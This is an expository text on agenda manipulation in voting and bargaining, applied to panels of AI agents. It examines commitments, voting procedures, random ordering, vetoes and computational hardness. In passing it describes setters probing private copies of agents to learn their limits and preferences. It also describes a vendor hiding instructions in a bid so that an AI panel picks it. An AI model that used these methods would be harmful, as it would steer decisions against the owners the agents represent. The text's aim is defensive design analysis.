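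If the agent keeps its limit secret, the vendor may still discover it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes a planning system that makes a first proposal that may fail, learns from the rejection what the other side wants, and then makes a better one. The system is meant to assist people, but a setter could use the same method. A vendor with a private copy of the storage agent could find a whole-number limit between 50 and 80 in at most five tests.

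A vendor that discovers the limit still can't exceed it, but the commitment works only if the vendor believes it. The vendor can still exploit terms the rule doesn't cover. If the rule limits the amount of storage but not the length of the contract, the vendor can offer 55 terabytes and insist on ten years.

An evaluator may need to commit even if the setter can't. According to the Coase conjecture, a seller who can't promise to keep its price high ends up competing with its own later offers, because patient buyers wait for a lower price. A setter's inability to commit could protect the evaluator in the same way, but Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, finds that the conjecture can fail when voters have an ideal amount and dislike both more and less.

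For example, suppose the company has no storage, and the vendor knows only that the agent's ideal is either 20 or 60. The vendor and the agent are both patient.

| Vendor's plan | Amount sold if the ideal is 20 | Amount sold if the ideal is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Offer only 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Offer 80, then 40 if the agent refuses | 40 | 80 |

An agent with an ideal of 60 accepts 80 because refusing would get it 40, which is just as far from its ideal. If the vendor thinks an ideal of 60 is less likely than one of 20, the two-offer plan sells more on average than either single offer. The vendor therefore gains from being able to revise its offer.

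The voters in Evdokimov's model can discuss their strategies but can't make binding agreements, and the setter still benefits from a second proposal. Requiring more votes can even help the setter. The second proposal then has to satisfy a voter who wants less, so it moves closer to the default. This makes waiting worse for voters who want more, so they may accept a larger first proposal.

### What makes a commitment credible in software

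Little has been published on binding commitments between AI agents. A commitment that exists only in a prompt is weak, because the model may not follow it and the owner can rewrite it. The commitment would be stronger if a separate program checked every vote and blocked any that broke it. Agents on the UOMI Network already vote under rules set in advance, and a blockchain program that controlled the votes of both A and B could enforce their pact.

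B would also need to know that A's owner had no other way to cast the vote and couldn't replace the program before the last round. With these safeguards, A wouldn't need to be resolute, because it couldn't accept the 35 points.

But an owner who can't change a rule can't correct a mistake in it either. The storage agent's owner might discover too late that 70 terabytes was the smallest plan available. Letting each owner cancel a commitment at any time would solve this, but A's owner could then cancel the pact just before the last vote. A better arrangement would require both owners to agree to any change. They could still correct a rule that was hurting them both, but B's owner would have no reason to release A to take the 35 points.

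## Changing the procedure

A commitment protects an evaluator by restricting how the evaluator can vote. A designer can instead restrict the setter, without changing the evaluators, by changing which options come to a vote, in what order, or how many votes they need to pass.

### A final vote against the original default

One of the easiest changes is to add a final vote after the setter has finished, in which the members choose between the result and the original default. The club would compare the café with the reading room, and Omar and Tess would vote the reading room back in.

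Under this rule, the final outcome is either the original default or something that beats it. So the setter does no better with extra rounds than with a single proposal, whether or not the members look ahead.

| Example | Original default | Setter's result with myopic members | Best result with the extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare room | reading room | café | gym or reading room |
| Hundred points | setter has 1 | setter has 97 | setter has 32 |
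| Club budget | $10 extra for books and for furniture | $40 extra for each | about $22 for books and $26 for furniture |
| Four options | z | w | y |

The extra vote doesn't help against a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The storage agent would still accept 80 terabytes, because 80 is no worse for it than the 20 it started with. The extra vote also works only if the original default is still available. A town can't return to a bridge that the highway department has demolished, and an agent caught in a money pump gets its money back only if the seller refunds the fees.

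Unlimited reconsideration would be worse. If members could reopen any decision at any time, the club could go from the café to the reading room, then to the gym and back to the café. If the secretary could reopen decisions too, it would have more rounds to exploit. The right to reconsider is safest if it belongs to the members and only lets them return to the original default.

### When the order makes no difference

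An agenda setter gains nothing by controlling the order if every order gives the same result. Under the amendment procedure, with an odd number of members and no ties, this happens exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, whether the members are myopic or look ahead.

The successive procedure gives the same guarantee only if members look ahead. If they instead approve an option only when they prefer it to everything still to come, the order can change the outcome unless a majority shares the same first choice, because any other option would fail if it came first. In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out that a Condorcet winner is certain to win under this rule only if it comes last or second to last.

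When no Condorcet winner exists, the amendment procedure still limits the setter more. Barberà and Gerber prove that, when voters look ahead, a setter who controls the order can get any outcome under the successive procedure that it could get under the amendment procedure, and sometimes others. An option that comes first in a successive agenda only has to beat whatever would win if it failed. Under the amendment procedure, it also has to beat what each later part of the agenda would produce on its own. The amendment procedure therefore never selects an option that everyone ranks below some other option, whereas the successive procedure can, as it did with w in the four-option example.

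Bredereck and colleagues also measured how often the order matters, using 136 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library. They assumed that voters were sincere and counted how many losing options could win under a different order.

| Number of options | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four | 15.7% | 0% |
| Five or more | 9.9% | 3.4% |

Every set of up to four options had a Condorcet winner, so the order made no difference under the amendment procedure. This is encouraging, but the rankings didn't come from parliaments or AI panels, and nobody had chosen the options to create a cycle. A setter who can write its own proposals may find a cycle much more often.

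The designer also has to fix the type of agenda, because a setter who can choose between types regains influence even over strategic voters. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* showed this for legislatures.

### Comparing everything at once

An evaluator is harder to exploit through the order of the options if it sees them all before choosing. The agent with a budget of 10 for office equipment would have bought package B if it had seen all three packages together. A buying agent that collects every offer before it pays can compare them instead of taking the first acceptable one.

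Collecting options and comparing them takes time and computation. Checking every pair among 20 options takes 190 comparisons, while the amendment procedure takes 19. Good offers may also expire while the agent waits for the rest.

In *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, Yang (2025) studies the full-amendment procedure, a version of the amendment procedure that often needs fewer comparisons. The first option wins if it beats every later one. Otherwise it drops out, and the next option faces the same test. For any given order, the winner is either the same as under the ordinary amendment procedure or an option that beats that winner. The same is true relative to the successive procedure.

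But the order still matters when there is a cycle. If the secretary puts the reading room first, it loses to the gym and drops out, and then the café beats the gym. Like the round robin for AI judges, this procedure makes more comparisons without resolving the cycle.

The club could instead compare every pair of options and keep the default unless one option beats all the others. This would save the reading room, but the club would also give up the gym, which a majority prefers to the reading room. A setter who likes the default could exploit this rule too. If the gym beat every other option, the setter could add one that beats the gym but loses to the reading room. No option would then beat all the others, so the club would keep the reading room.

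### Drawing lots for the order

If the club draws the order at random, the secretary can no longer put the café last. With myopic members and the amendment procedure, the café's chance of winning falls from certainty to one in three.

The secretary can recover some of this advantage by adding options. With two versions of the gym on the list, the café wins in 5 of every 12 orders, or about 42%, and its chance approaches 50% as the number of versions grows. The extra gyms help because they tend to eliminate the reading room, the only option that beats the café. Someone other than the secretary should therefore remove near-duplicates before the draw.

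The secretary must not be able to repeat the draw either. With up to three attempts, it would have about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of getting an order that favours the café. A fixed rotation is easier to check than a random draw, but a setter who knows the rotation can wait until its option comes last.

Shuffling a list also stops a marketplace from selling the best position. But an AI agent that favours the top row will still favour whichever product is there, so its owner may get a worse product by chance. Shuffling doesn't help if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, because there is no list to shuffle. It can also break up a sensible sequence, such as setting a total budget before deciding how to spend it.

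### Letting others add options

Voters can't choose an option that isn't on the ballot, however the options are ordered or compared. *Non-Manipulable Agenda Setting for Voting with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Nakamura, 2021) gives an example with five voters and four options along a line, which we can think of as budgets. All five voters like the third-smallest budget best. One setter proposes its own favourite, the smallest, and another proposes its favourite, the second smallest. The voters choose the second smallest because nobody proposed their favourite.

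Nakamura proves that no voting rule can guarantee that setters will put a unanimous favourite on the ballot, even if the rule always picks such a favourite when it is there. Paying the setters whose proposal wins can solve the problem when voters have single-peaked preferences and the rule picks the median voter's choice. The payment can be tiny, but it is certain to work only if no setter cares which option wins. For example, a designer could pay an independent AI system to draft options, but a vendor that earns more from a large contract would still have a reason to leave out small ones.

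Evaluators could also make proposals themselves. In the shared storage example, an agent that could propose 50 terabytes would defeat the vendor's offer of 100, provided the vendor had to honour the result. This would counter gatekeeping, but whoever proposes last could again gain most of the power.

Members may also choose not to use their right to add issues to the agenda. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, study groups that first form an agenda of issues and then vote on each one. They find that under two prominent voting procedures, members may leave essentially any set of issues off the agenda in equilibrium. Which issues they leave off depends in subtle ways on their preferences.

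### Unanimity and vetoes

If every change needs every member's consent, the proof that swaps can't hurt a consistent evaluator applies to each member separately, so no member can end up with an option they like less than the default. In the points example, no change would pass under this rule. If only some members have a veto, only those members are protected.

Requiring unanimity also blocks changes that would help almost everyone. In Fuad Ali's bargaining games, the rule protected the AI representatives mostly by leaving them with the default. On a larger panel, one faulty or bribed evaluator could stop every decision.

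Unanimity can even increase the setter's power if the setter chooses the default. In Barberà and Gerber's main model of the amendment procedure, the later option in the order is the default, which stands unless enough members support the earlier one. The club's members never all agree on which of two options is better, so under unanimity the last option always wins, and the secretary can get the café chosen by putting it last.

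Barberà and Gerber prove that, in this model, unanimity gives the setter at least as many possible outcomes as any other voting threshold. Simple majority makes the order irrelevant for the widest range of preferences, but when the order does matter, another threshold sometimes limits the setter more. In one of their examples, with five voters and three options, the setter can get any of the three under simple majority or unanimity, but only two if a change needs four votes.

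### How hard it is to find a winning agenda

A defence might also make manipulation too hard to plan. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is for a chair who knows every voter's preferences to control an election by adding or removing candidates or voters. They found that the difficulty depends on the voting rule. For example, when the candidate with the most first choices wins, it is easy to work out which voters to add but hard to work out which candidates to add.

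"Easy" here means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Hard" means the problem is NP-hard or similarly difficult, so nobody knows a method this fast in every case.

Bredereck and colleagues asked about the order of votes instead, and found that a setter can easily find a winning order under both procedures. For the successive procedure with sincere voters, the setter builds the agenda from the end:

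1. Put the option it wants last.
2. In front of it, put any option that no majority prefers to everything already in the agenda.
3. Repeat until every option has a place. If no remaining option qualifies, no order will work.

To get a café, the secretary puts it last. The gym goes just before it because the gym loses to the café. The reading room goes first because only Tess prefers it to both the gym and the café. When the members vote in this order, they reject the reading room, then the gym, and end up with the café.

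Under the amendment procedure, the setter looks for a majority path that ends at the option it wants. With nine evaluators and 50 options, this takes on the order of 150,000 basic steps, which a computer can do in well under a second.

Yang extended Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's questions to these two procedures. The table combines Yang's results with those of Bredereck and colleagues.

| What the setter wants to work out | Amendment | Successive |
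|---|---|---|
| Which order makes an option win | easy | easy |
| Which options to add or remove | easy | hard |
| Which voters to add or remove to make an option win | hard | hard |
| Which voters to add or remove to make an option lose | hard | easy |
| Whether an option could win, knowing only part of the voters' preferences | hard | hard |
| Whether an option is certain to win, knowing only part of the voters' preferences | hard | easy |

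The amendment procedure limits a setter who controls the order, but makes it easier to work out which options to add or remove. Yang concludes that neither procedure is best against every kind of manipulation.

Even the computationally hard problems offer little protection when there are few options, because a program can check every possibility. Ten options can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a setter who can add any subset of ten extra options has only 1,024 combinations to try. Bredereck and colleagues prove more generally that the problems with partly known preferences become manageable when there are few options.

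Hardness also describes the worst case, and Yang notes that experiments have often found quick solutions to hard election problems. A setter needs only one good agenda for its panel, not a method that always works. It can use an AI system to search for promising agendas, then check each one by counting votes. If it has private copies of the evaluators, it can also learn their preferences by asking them to compare each pair of options. Ten options require 45 comparisons per evaluator, plus repeats if the answers are noisy. The setter then no longer faces the hard problem of planning with partial knowledge.

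### Protection from the setter can help special interests

Outsiders other than the setter may also want to influence a panel. A vendor could bribe the owner of an AI delegate, or hide instructions in a bid that make the panel choose that bid once. Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that when the order of votes never matters, forcing a favourite policy through in this way never backfires on the group that does it.

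They illustrate this with a committee that chooses one policy in each of three periods. Members are unsure how well the policies work, and trying one changes their opinion of that policy only. Left alone, the committee would choose policy B first and then policy A twice. A special-interest group wants A chosen as often as possible and can impose it in the first period.

The committee might regret this. Trying A instead of B changes the opinions its members hold at the start of the second period. They might then choose C, and yet another option in the third period, so A would win once instead of twice.

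This can't happen if there is always a Condorcet winner and the committee always chooses it:

- **First period.** The committee would have chosen B, so B beats every other policy. The group forces A through instead.
- **Second period.** Only opinions about A have changed, so B still beats everything except perhaps A. The committee must choose A or B.
- **Third period.** If the committee chose A in the second period, A has already won twice. If it chose B, it has now tried A and B once each, just as it would have done without the group. Its members therefore have the same opinions as they would have had, and they choose A.

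The general theorem covers any number of policies and periods, and it allows trials to have uncertain results. If the order never matters, the group's interference never lowers the chance that A has won at least a given number of times by a given date, and it raises that chance in at least one case.

Anesi and Yu also describe a committee with a majority cycle where interference does backfire. It has one safe policy and two risky ones, and the group favours one of the risky ones. Without interference, the committee tries the other risky policy first, is disappointed, and then chooses the group's favourite in every later period. If the group forces its favourite through first, one member's estimate of that policy's value falls from 3.1 to about 2.9. The safe policy is worth 3 to this member, so a majority now prefers the safe policy, and the committee never returns to the group's favourite.

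Special interests may still be able to interfere successfully in a committee with cycles. The theorem also leaves out the cost of interference. In the three-period example, the group might only change the sequence from B, A, A to A, B, A. It would get its first win earlier but no extra wins, which may not be worth a bribe.

The argument can apply to a myopic AI panel, because a Condorcet winner always wins under the amendment procedure even if nobody looks ahead. But if the panel is stateless and sees the same information each time, forcing A through gives it one win and doesn't affect later choices. The theorem is more relevant to panels that keep records of how past choices turned out. With such a panel, a vendor that wins one contract through hidden instructions would also gain a track record, and a better voting procedure would not prevent this.

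Even for these panels, the theorem requires that trying A never changes how the evaluators compare B with C. A language model might violate this condition by rating similar vendors lower after a bad month with one cloud vendor. The extra text in its prompt could affect other comparisons too. A Condorcet winner must also exist at the start and after every possible series of trials. If either condition fails, a vendor that forces A through could lose later contracts as a result.
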